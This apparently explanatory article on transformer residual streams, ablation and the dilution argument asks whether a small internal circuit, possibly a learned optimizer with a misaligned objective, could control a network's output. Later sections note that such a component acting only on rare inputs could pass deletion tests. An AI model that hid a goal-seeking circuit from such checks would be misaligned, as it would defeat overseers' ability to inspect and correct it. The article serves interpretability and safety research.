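# How a small circuit could control the output of a residual network

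## Residual streams, circuits and the question of control

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The design began in image recognition, and almost every large language model now uses some form of it. These models are transformers. They take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for each possible next token. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds to it. The prediction depends on the resulting sum at the last position.

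Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, but researchers must then investigate what the layers compute. Work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has found parts that perform recognizable functions. It is less clear how much any one part can matter, because its output is added to the same sum as the output of every other part. This matters for AI safety because training might produce a small part that searches for outputs serving some objective of its own, inside a network that otherwise does no such thing. The danger would depend on how much that part could influence the rest of the network.

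### The running sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream. It does no processing itself. It is a channel through which layers communicate, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For the last position, after the last layer:

x = e + c1 + c2 + ... + cN

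Here e is the token embedding, a vector that the network looks up for the token at that position. Each c is the write of one component, the vector that an attention head or an MLP layer (both explained below) adds on the given input. Elhage and colleagues analyzed only toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. This limits what their findings about particular heads can show. The equation still holds at any size because it follows from the architecture.

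A model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP layer, has N = 156 if each head and each MLP layer counts as one component. An MLP layer's write is a sum over thousands of neurons, so one could also count each neuron as a component. Any claim that a part is "one among N" depends on this choice.

What a component writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to clear space. A vector that layer 3 adds is therefore normally still there when layer 40 reads the stream. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, one part of a residual network can directly affect another many layers later. Two heads can also write to separate subspaces and barely interact, because a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models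 and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Space is still limited, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below already outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

Some recent models complicate the equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of open-weight models, describes several parallel streams in place of one, with this update at each layer:

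X_new = B X + C F(A X)

The matrix A combines the streams into an input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The final state is still a sum of writes, but every later B redistributes each write among the streams. DeepSeek's designers require the entries of B to be nonnegative and its rows and columns to sum to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying anything. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* that such designs are "increasingly adopted in frontier language models". They also found that a version with no mixing, which returns to plain addition, performs about as well. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead replace the fixed sum with a weighted one, in which the network computes how much of each earlier layer's output to take. For models of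 these kinds, the simple equation needs an input-dependent weight in front of its terms.

### What the components do

In the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the last token, "cabinet", is singular, but the subject, "keys", is plural. To predict "are" rather than "is" as the next word, a transformer has to move information from the position of "keys" to the last position, and only attention heads move information between positions.

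A head does this in two separable operations. To settle where to attend, it multiplies the stream at the last position by one matrix, which gives a query, and the stream at each position up to that point by another matrix, which gives a key per position. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the head's width, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. To settle what to copy, it multiplies the stream at each position j by a value matrix W_V, averages the results using the attention weights a_j, and maps the average back to the width of the stream with an output matrix W_O:

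c_head = sum over j of a_j W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues name the two halves the QK circuit (query and key) and the OV circuit (output and value). Apart from normalization, a head's only nonlinearity is in how it computes its attention weights, so with those weights held fixed, the head is a linear function of the streams it reads. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and have an OV circuit that carries grammatical number. It would then add a vector meaning roughly "plural subject" at the last position.

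An MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes its output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get an activation. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream, so the input affects only how much of that vector the neuron adds. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues report much less success in understanding them, so the algebra of attention heads covers the smaller part of a real model.

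Modern transformers normalize the stream before a head or an MLP layer takes it as input. In the common variant, RMSNorm, the network divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, written σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. After normalization, the stream's direction matters but its length hardly does, so a write of fixed size has less effect in later layers if the stream has grown longer.

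### From the sum to a choice between two words

The network normalizes the final stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's unembedding vector with the normalized stream is that token's logit, its raw score. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. When only "are" and "is" are in play, the probability depends on nothing but the difference between their logits, and under RMSNorm that difference is

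logit(are) − logit(is) = (u_are − u_is) · (e + c1 + ... + cN) / σ

where u_are and u_is are the two unembedding vectors with the learned gains folded in. The vector u_are − u_is is the readout direction for this pair of words. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, each component makes its own separate contribution to the difference. There is one catch, which is that σ itself depends on every write. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by fixing σ at the value it took when the model ran, after which the logits are exactly linear in the writes. Interpretability researchers call the resulting bookkeeping direct logit attribution.

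Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with u_are = (1, 1) and u_is = (1, −1), and the network consists of one head followed by one MLP layer. All the figures are invented, and the table leaves out the division by σ.

| Term | Vector | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Head attending to "keys" | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | +4 |
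| MLP layer | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Final stream | (3, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1 |

The head outweighs the other two terms, so "are" gets the higher logit. σ is about 2.15, so the logit difference after normalization is about 0.47 and the probability of "are" is 61 percent. Since σ is positive and divides both logits, it affects how confident the prediction is but cannot change which word is more likely.

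### Ablation, direct effects and indirect effects

In the table, the head is credited with +4. Researchers check such a credit by ablation, which means removing a component's write, or replacing it with something else, and seeing what changes. Ferrando and colleagues list several replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average write over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its write on some other input. The choice matters because zeros can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, in which case we may learn little from the damage about the component's ordinary role. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that mean ablation preserves the overall statistics and removes only what depended on the particular input.

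If we delete the head's write from the example and leave everything else unchanged, the raw difference falls from +1 to −3, and the probability of "are" falls from 61 to 20 percent (22 percent if we recompute σ). This change of −4 is the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that goes straight from its write to the logits. But the MLP layer after the head takes the head's write as part of its input. If we run the network again without the head, the MLP layer may write something different, say (1, 0.5) instead of (1, −0.5). The difference is then −1, so the total effect of the ablation is only −2. The indirect effect, which goes through later components, is +2 and cancels half of the direct effect.

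McGrath and colleagues define the three quantities this way and note that an ordinary ablation measures the total effect, while direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect. *Successor Heads* (2023) isolates the direct effect by ablating at the very end of the model. It subtracts the head's original output from the final residual stream and adds the substitute, so that no later layer can react. Path patching, a technique from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), separates a head's direct influence on the logits from the influence that passes through other heads. The direct and total effects can differ. In Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that the two components with the largest direct effects had significantly lower total effects.

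Conversely, a component can matter a great deal with no direct effect. The clearest small case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head has already added, at the position of "Lovelace", a record that the token before it was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches keys carrying exactly that record, so its attention lands on "Lovelace".
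3. Its OV circuit copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises that token's logit.

The record in step 1 is at an earlier position and is not part of the sum from which the network computes this prediction, so its direct effect on the prediction is zero. But without the record, the induction head would have nothing to match. The two heads form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

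### Whether a small part can steer the whole

Most known circuits are modest in this way, and a network could consist entirely of them. It would then be a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that training has tuned to give good answers on typical inputs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, contrast such a network with one that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on a system's mechanism, not its behavior. A bottle cap that someone has optimized to hold water in a bottle does so very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

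An optimizer that arises through training may have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Its internal objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and both would produce the same behavior in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

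"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term mesa-optimizer for a whole network that is itself an optimizer, and explicitly warns against applying it to a subsystem. The question of control concerns a case this usage leaves aside, a network made mostly of heuristics in which one part, here called a learned optimizer, runs a search. If the learned optimizer can determine the network's output, the network will behave in important respects like an optimizer, however many heuristics it contains. Otherwise, a bad objective in the learned optimizer may do little harm.

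A component dominates over a stated set of inputs if it varies the readout by more than all the other components together. A large contribution alone is not enough to determine the output. A head that added +4 toward "are" on every prompt, for example, would bias the network without distinguishing plural subjects from singular ones.

According to the dilution argument, a small circuit will rarely control the output of a residual network, because what it writes to the residual stream is one term in a sum of hundreds or thousands, and the other terms will usually outweigh it. Viewing residual networks as ensembles of many short paths suggests the same.

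One counterargument is that a choice between two words depends on the sum only through its projection onto one direction. A few components could determine that projection by contributing strongly along it while the other contributions cancel or point in other directions. They could also act as gates that change how strongly other components act, in which case the size of their own contributions would hardly matter.

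No single text makes this second case in full, so it has to be assembled from separate literatures, including the algebra of the unembedding, experiments that add trained vectors to the stream, circuit analysis, and research on attention and routing. Any one of these pieces could be wrong even if the others are right. A complete case would show only that a small circuit can steer a network. Whether that circuit could be an optimizer depends on other evidence, mainly from studies of planning inside networks.

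## The case for dilution in residual networks

The dilution argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The output of a residual network is a sum over many paths from input to output.
2. These paths depend little on one another.
3. Therefore no single path matters much.

The argument is incomplete. A sum of a thousand independent terms can still depend mostly on one of them if that term is much larger than the rest, so the conclusion also requires the paths to contribute comparable amounts. A conclusion about paths also may not hold for circuits, because one component can lie on many paths. Still, experiments, some of them from 2026, support both premises.

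### Unrolling the sum into paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, introduced the path view to explain why residual image classifiers keep working after someone removes a layer. They call each unit that writes to the stream a module. With three modules f, g and h and an input z, the network computes

z1 = z + f(z)

z2 = z1 + g(z1)

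z3 = z2 + h(z2)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

z3 = z + f(z) + g(z + f(z)) + h(z + f(z) + g(z + f(z)))

In a residual network with three modules, information can pass through or skip each one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips every module, three pass through one module, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. In general, n modules give 2^n paths, so 54 modules give about 18 quadrillion. A three-module network without skip connections computes h(g(f(z))) and has only one path.

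A single path is a vanishingly small part of such a network, but each module lies on half of the paths.

### Deleting and reordering modules

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted one module at a time, without retraining, leaving only the skip connection in its place. For most modules the error rate did not noticeably change, but it rose modestly for the few that reduce the resolution of the image. Removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In the path view, deleting a module leaves half of the residual network's paths intact, while removing a layer from VGG breaks its only path. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave similar results, although its resolution-reducing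 modules mattered more.

Next, Veit and colleagues deleted several modules at random. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as it does when an ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are averaged) loses members. Ten deletions leave 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand. The error was then around 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the intact network and 90 percent for guessing. They call this a slight drop in performance, but the error more than tripled. After twenty deletions, performance dropped severely.

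In a third test they swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, which put some late processing before early processing. Although each moved module received inputs unlike those in training, the error again grew smoothly with the amount of disorder.

Path lengths help to explain this tolerance. Each module is either on a path or off it, so path length follows a binomial distribution, and in the 54-module network more than 95 percent of paths cross between 19 and 35 modules. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, along single paths of each length in the trained network, and found that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of modules crossed. When they accounted for the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. To check that the long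 paths were dispensable, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active for each batch of images. It reached an error of 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for ordinary training.

Short paths are much more likely to survive a deletion. When d of n modules disappear, the fraction of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. With ten deletions from 54 modules, 34 percent of the paths of length 5 survive, and 10 percent of those of length 10. At the average length of 27, only about one path in 2,800 does. Similarly, a single module lies on half of all paths but on only 9 to 31 percent of the paths with 5 to 17 modules. If the short paths do most of the work, deleting one module removes a modest share of what counts.

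### The expansion to second order

The experiments show ensemble-like behavior without giving a formula for the ensemble. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive one. They put a scale factor λ in front of each module, so that a module F turns z into z + λF(z). For two modules the output is

z + λF1(z) + λF2(z + λF1(z))

If λ is small, F2 receives an input only slightly different from z, and a Taylor expansion gives

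F2(z + λF1(z)) = F2(z) + λF2′(z)F1(z) + terms of order λ²

Here F2′(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F2 at z. It describes how the module's output changes when its input changes a little. Repeating the step for n modules yields what Dherin and Munn call the Residual Expansion Theorem:

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fi(z) + λ² Σ Fj′(z)Fi(z) + terms of order λ³ and higher

The first sum runs over all modules and the second over all pairs in which i comes before j.

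The term z is the input passing straight through. The first-order sum has n terms. In each, one module acts on the original input as if no other module existed, so this part is a sum of separate shallow models. The second-order sum has n(n − 1)/2 terms, or 1,431 for 54 modules. Each gives the change in module j's write that results from module i's write. It is a linear approximation to module j, applied to the output of module i, rather than the composition Fj(Fi(z)) that the picture of a path through both modules might suggest. The higher orders involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret.

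The first-order sum supports the dilution argument, but the second-order sum complicates it. Module i appears in a second-order term with every later module. If those modules are sensitive to the direction in which module i writes, as they would be if module i gated them, its influence can far exceed its first-order term.

λ determines how much the pairs count. With λ = 1/n, the first-order sum is a plain average, and Dherin and Munn could train 1,000-layer networks on CIFAR-10 without the normalization layers that deep networks usually need. But the larger factor 1/√n gave better accuracy (89.0 against 87.5 percent at 100 layers, and 86.8 against 81.5 percent at 1,000). It also leaves more room for interaction. If all terms had the same size and direction, the second-order sum in a network of 100 modules would be about half as large as the first-order sum with λ = 1/n, and about five times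 as large with λ = 1/√n.

Dherin and Munn present the theorem as proof that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging an ensemble. That reading is safest when λ is small. An ordinary residual network has λ = 1 and relies on normalization to control the sum, so the first two orders are not guaranteed to capture most of what the network does.

### Averaging over similar layers in language models

The idea of averaging carries over from the image classifiers of 2016 to present language models, despite their differences in size, task and architecture. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* that dividing all logits by the number of components does not change which token has the highest logit. Summing the components' logits therefore gives the same top token as averaging them.

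They then apply a standard result about averages:

error of the average = average error of the members − average spread of the members around their mean

All three quantities are squared distances. If the correct logit is 10 and two layers give 8 and 12, each layer has an error of 4, the spread is also 4, and the average is correct. If both give 8, the spread is zero and the average has an error of 4, the same as each layer. Adding a layer therefore helps only if it differs from the others in a useful way. Kamigaito and colleagues also show that, under an independence assumption, each added layer helps less than the one before.

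More direct evidence comes from the way prediction error depends on depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, a paper from February 2026, split a language model's loss into separate parts:

loss = a / m^α + b / ℓ^β + c / D^γ + L0

Here m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers, D the amount of training data, and L0 the error that no model could remove. They fitted the formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models and found β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

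Liu and colleagues considered three explanations of what layers do. Each layer might build more abstract features from those before it, the layers might take small steps along a smooth trajectory, or they might all approximate much the same transformation, with errors that partly cancel. To compare these explanations, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens. Most of the exceptions the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth, as if the same work were divided among more layers. This counts against the idea that additional layers handle new levels of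 abstraction.

Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth trajectory. When small networks were trained for long enough to imitate a smooth process, their loss fell with the third power of depth. Networks trained to imitate a process with independent random layers had an exponent close to 1, like the language models.

The averaging explanation predicts that exponent. If each of ℓ layers contributes an error of size 1/ℓ and the errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

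This is the best evidence for dilution in language models, but it describes only the average behavior of the middle layers, for most tokens. The first and last layers turn the stream by almost 90 degrees. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cannot show what any individual layer does, and that another mechanism might produce the same scaling. They think layers probably form groups with different functions, and that averaging happens within each group. To illustrate this, they gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name of the building, and restored the original internal state at one place at a time. Restoring it in either of two groups of layers brought back the answer "Seattle". The earlier group combined the tokens of the name, and the later one extracted the city. A circuit that spanned a whole group would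 not have to compete with near-copies of itself elsewhere in the network.

A follow-up from October 2026 looks for the source of the averaging. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trained simplified attention-only networks to find the two items in a context most similar to a query and return the average of their labels. With softmax attention, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers L, down to a floor. They explain this with an exact formula for the squared error:

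error = C + (A − C) / L

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the error that layers share, measured as the average product of two different layers' errors. If the errors are independent and centered on zero, C is zero and the total error approaches zero as depth increases. If all layers make the same mistake, C equals A and adding layers doesn't reduce the error. In the experiments, C settled at a constant above zero. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one layer, which would seem to include the effect of a small circuit with its own objective.

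But the design guarantees this result. Peng and colleagues keep the context representations fixed, so no layer can change what another reads, and they multiply every layer's update by 1/L, so no layer can gain extra weight by writing more strongly. An ordinary transformer has neither restriction. Peng and colleagues still saw signs of inverse-depth scaling after loosening several of their simplifications, including the fixed context, but they say the mechanism may not operate in full language models. On an easier task, copying the label of the single closest item, one layer was enough and adding more didn't help. They also raise the possibility that in real models "a few layers perform the essential computation" while the others mainly average out leftover errors. Such a model would follow the same scaling law, but control would be diluted very little.

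### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Scaling laws say nothing directly about whether one layer depends on another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured the relative change in what each later layer wrote:

change = ‖original write − new write‖ / ‖original write‖

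For each pair of layers, they took the largest value over all positions and prompts. The prompts were ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to missing layers. They report that in one of those studies, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad knowledge test but a substantial effect on mathematics.

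Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions also hardly changed the computation at later positions, apart from the effect of a few layers near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. Consistent with this, the writes shrink sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers.

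The argument for dilution assumes that layers act independently, which holds fairly well in the second half of the network. Its conclusion does not follow, though, because skipping one of these layers affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues describe the late layers as performing "important, but independent, computations". A layer that writes directly to the logits can change the answer without further processing by later layers.

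The premise is doubtful in the first half of the network, because those layers build on one another. In a variant of the experiment that shows this dependence more clearly, the researchers subtracted one layer's write from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread any further. Most pairs of layers showed little effect on later tokens, but a few isolated pairs, whose layers were not always close together, showed a strong one. This pattern is typical of mechanisms like the induction heads described earlier.

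Other results in the same paper support dilution. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of an independently trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as one would expect if the larger model performs similar computations in smaller steps. The models also did not rely more on their later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that require more steps of reasoning.

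### Whether the paths form an ensemble

Much of the disagreement is about the word "ensemble". The public reviews from NIPS, the conference that accepted *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), contain most of the objections that still apply. One reviewer pointed out that the paper gives no definition of the term, "not even a rough definition". The published paper concedes that residual networks are "not strict ensembles" and claims only that they behave similarly.

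Another reviewer objected that the unrolled equation is a sum over 2^n paths only if the modules are linear. Otherwise, a module's output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input. Take the ReLU function, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If one path delivers 2 and another delivers −3, ReLU returns 0 for their sum, but applying it to each value separately and adding the results gives 2. Whether the first path has any effect therefore depends on what arrives along the second. In the three-module equation above, there are eight paths, but the output is a sum of only four terms, the input and one write per module. The argument can still treat the output as a sum, but with n + 1 terms instead of 2^n, and each write may depend on all the writes before it.

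Paths through a residual network also share modules, unlike the models in an ordinary ensemble, which are trained separately so that a fault in one doesn't affect the others. Each module lies on half of the paths, with the same weights in each, and training adjusts all the paths together. A systematic error in one module therefore affects every path through it.

The deletion experiments also have a simpler explanation. One of the NIPS reviewers suggested that each module's output is small compared with the total, and had run experiments that confirmed this. Robustness to deletion then shows that the individual writes are small, which is a weaker claim than that many independent models can replace a missing one. The same reviewer warned of an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all give the same answer. It would survive the loss of any one member because the others are copies, but Kamigaito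 and colleagues' formula shows that without spread among the members, their average is no better than they are individually.

There is some evidence that paths of different lengths are not interchangeable. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, confirmed that path lengths in standard residual networks closely follow the binomial distribution. They then took a trained image classifier whose paths all had the same length and gradually made parts of it linear, which shortens paths because linear steps add no effective depth. In one version, single channels within a layer could become linear, which produced a mixture of short and long paths. In the other, each layer was treated as a whole, so all paths kept a common length. Once the average path crossed fewer than about 12 nonlinear units, the mixed networks classified ImageNet pictures more accurately than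 the uniform ones. They take this as a sign that mixed depth suits natural data, beyond making networks easier to train. The result also suggests that short and long paths contribute different things, so losing one kind could do damage that the other cannot repair.

Nor is the effective ensemble the same throughout training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, analyzed residual networks with mathematics from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In their model of a network with p layers, paths of length r have a weight proportional to

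C(p − 1, r − 1) β^r

where β increases with the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, nearly all of this weight is concentrated around the length pβ/(1 + β). That is a third of the full depth for β = 0.5 and two thirds for β = 2. With a common way of initializing the weights, β starts below 1, so that paths shorter than half the depth dominate. The scale then grows during training, mainly through the adjustable factors in batch normalization, and longer paths take over.

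A module lies on a fraction r/p of the paths of length r. Moving the dominant length from a third of the depth to two thirds therefore doubles each module's share of the paths of the dominant length, and each of those paths has more places where another module can interfere. It is unclear how far this goes in practice. Littwin and Wolf admit that the model's independence assumptions do not hold, and the network in which they observed growing factors had only ten layers. Veit and colleagues found that short paths carried the gradient in a fully trained network. Littwin and Wolf agree with the reviewers on the main point, calling the result "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies".

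The case for dilution also assumes that the terms are of comparable size. When an ensemble averages probabilities, each of its N members can change the result by at most 1/N, but a sum of logits has no such limit. If 99 components each raise one token's logit by 0.01 and a single component raises another's by 2, the second token ends up ahead by about 1. Weight decay, normalization and the training data may all make such lopsided contributions less likely, but the architecture allows them.

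### What an average over inputs can miss

Suppose a component reverses the network's answer on one input in 10,000 and does nothing on the others. Deleting it can change the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, because the network's other answers stay the same. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, so deleting the component would change one answer there on average. On a graph of error rates, this component would look like one that does nothing, even though it decides the answer on the inputs where it acts.

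Average loss is hardly more sensitive. If the component raises the loss by 10 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by 0.001. The formula Liu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data differs from the measured loss by 0.4 percent on average. For a loss of 2.5, that error is about 0.01, ten times the rise caused by the component.

Csordás and colleagues were aware of the problem, and took the maximum effect instead of the mean because some later layers might matter only rarely. That helps only if the sample contains one of the rare cases. For a behavior that occurs on one input in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one example among k random inputs is

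1 − 0.9999^k

If a behavior occurs on one input in 10,000, a deletion test on ten randomly chosen inputs has a 0.1 percent chance of including at least one where it occurs. The chance is just under 10 percent with a thousand inputs, and reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000. If the behavior depends on something that never occurs in the test data, no sample from those data is large enough. A learned optimizer that intervened only in unusual situations could therefore pass every deletion test of this kind.

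Even on the inputs that a tester does try, deletion can understate a write's effect, because later components may compensate for the missing write. Deletion also shows only what the network does without the write, not how far the output would move if the same component wrote more strongly or in another direction.

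## A component's share of the sum and its share of the decision

A residual network adds up its components' writes, but it chooses between two words by projecting the total onto one direction. A component can therefore have a small part in the sum and a large part in the choice, or the reverse. To compare the two, let x be the final residual stream, c one component's write and r the readout direction for two tokens:

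norm share = (c · x) / (x · x)

decision share = (c · r) / (x · r)

Shares of either kind add up to 100 percent over all the terms of the sum, including the embedding. If the writes are at right angles to one another, a norm share is simply the squared length of the write divided by the squared length of the sum. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the invented vectors used earlier give these figures:

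| Term | Norm share | Decision share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | 59% | −200% |
| Head attending to "keys" | 11% | +400% |
| MLP layer | 30% | −100% |

The head accounts for about a ninth of the squared length. Its push toward "are" is still four times the final difference, because the embedding and the MLP layer both push toward "is".

### Dominant, pivotal and necessary components

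When a component's decision share is above 100 percent, removing its write and holding everything else fixed makes the other token win. The component is then pivotal on that input.

A component may be pivotal only because the margin is small. Suppose 51 components each add 0.1 toward "are" and 50 components each add 0.101 toward "is". The final difference is 0.05, so each of the 51 has a decision share of 200 percent, and removing any one of them reverses the answer. As the margin approaches zero, every component on the winning side becomes pivotal, however little it contributes. A large decision share on one prompt with a small margin is therefore weak evidence of control.

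Dominance is a property over many inputs. If s is a component's contribution to the readout for a fixed pair of tokens, and o the total contribution of everything else, the component dominates when

Var(s) > Var(o)

where Var is the variance over those inputs. A constant contribution fails this test because it has no variance. A component can pass it and still never change the answer, however. If s varies between −4 and +4 while the others always contribute −100, the component dominates, but the network always answers "is". To control the choice, a component must also vary enough to overcome any constant lean in the rest.

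A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior disappears without it. For example, one component might always add +4 to the score for "are" minus the score for "is", while the others add −3 for plural subjects and −5 for singular ones. The total is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so the network answers correctly. Without the constant component, it always answers "is". That component is therefore necessary for the correct plural answers, but all the information about the subject comes from the others. A dominant component may also be unnecessary, if another makes the same contribution when it is missing.

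Small trained networks can have dominant parts. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to 50 small transformers that classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation studied in number theory, as having rank 0 or rank 1. On average, the second layer's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much to the logit difference as the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times as much as a single attention head. All heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits. But an MLP layer has many neurons, so this does not show that a small circuit controlled the output.

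### How many directions a choice reads

For a choice among k tokens, only the differences between their logits matter. We can pick one token as a reference and subtract its unembedding vector from each of the others, which gives k − 1 vectors. The difference between any other pair of unembedding vectors is the difference between two of these. The choice therefore depends on the stream through at most k − 1 directions, and fewer if some of the vectors are linear combinations of others. With 4,096 dimensions and ten candidate words, at least 4,087 dimensions do not directly affect which word wins.

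When there is no obvious alternative to compare a token with, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the token's unembedding vector minus the average over the vocabulary. Like the difference between two tokens' vectors, this removes any contribution that raises all logits equally.

The two-word case is a simplification, because a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for such work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a stream of only 768 dimensions, so its full set of logits could depend on every dimension. A token can also get the highest total score without getting the highest score from any one component. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The path straight from the input gives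 its highest score to "Mrs", the path through attention to "ely", and the path through the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. In a case like this, the component that matters most for choosing "E" over "ely" may not be the one that matters most for choosing "E" over "ATION".

### One aligned write among many random ones

To see how much one write can affect the readout, suppose it has length 1 and points exactly along the readout direction. Suppose also that N other writes, each of length 1, point in independent random directions in a stream of d dimensions.

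1. The aligned write contributes 1 to the readout (taking r to have length 1).
2. Each other write contributes the cosine of its angle to r. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the average is 0.
3. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1. In a random direction, no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The squared cosine therefore also averages 1/d.
4. The variances of independent contributions add, so the other writes together have a variance of N/d and a standard deviation of √(N/d).

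The aligned write exceeds the typical combined readout of all the others by a factor of

1 / √(N/d) = √(d/N)

A model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, has 1,056 components. If the embedding counts as another write, each component's write is added to 1,056 others. The combined readout of those others has a standard deviation of √(1056/4096), or 0.51. The aligned write has about 0.1 percent of the squared norm, but its readout is about twice that standard deviation. If the random total is roughly normally distributed, the other writes outweigh the aligned one only 2.4 percent of the time.

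If the aligned write were three times as long, it would still have under 1 percent of the squared norm, but its readout would be about 6 times the standard deviation of the others' combined readout. The others would then outweigh it in about two cases per billion.

Suppose the write of length 1 points toward "are" on half of the inputs and toward "is" on the other half, while the other writes take new random directions on each input. Its contribution to the readout has a variance of 1 and theirs together have a variance of 0.26, so it supplies about 80 percent of the variation in the readout.

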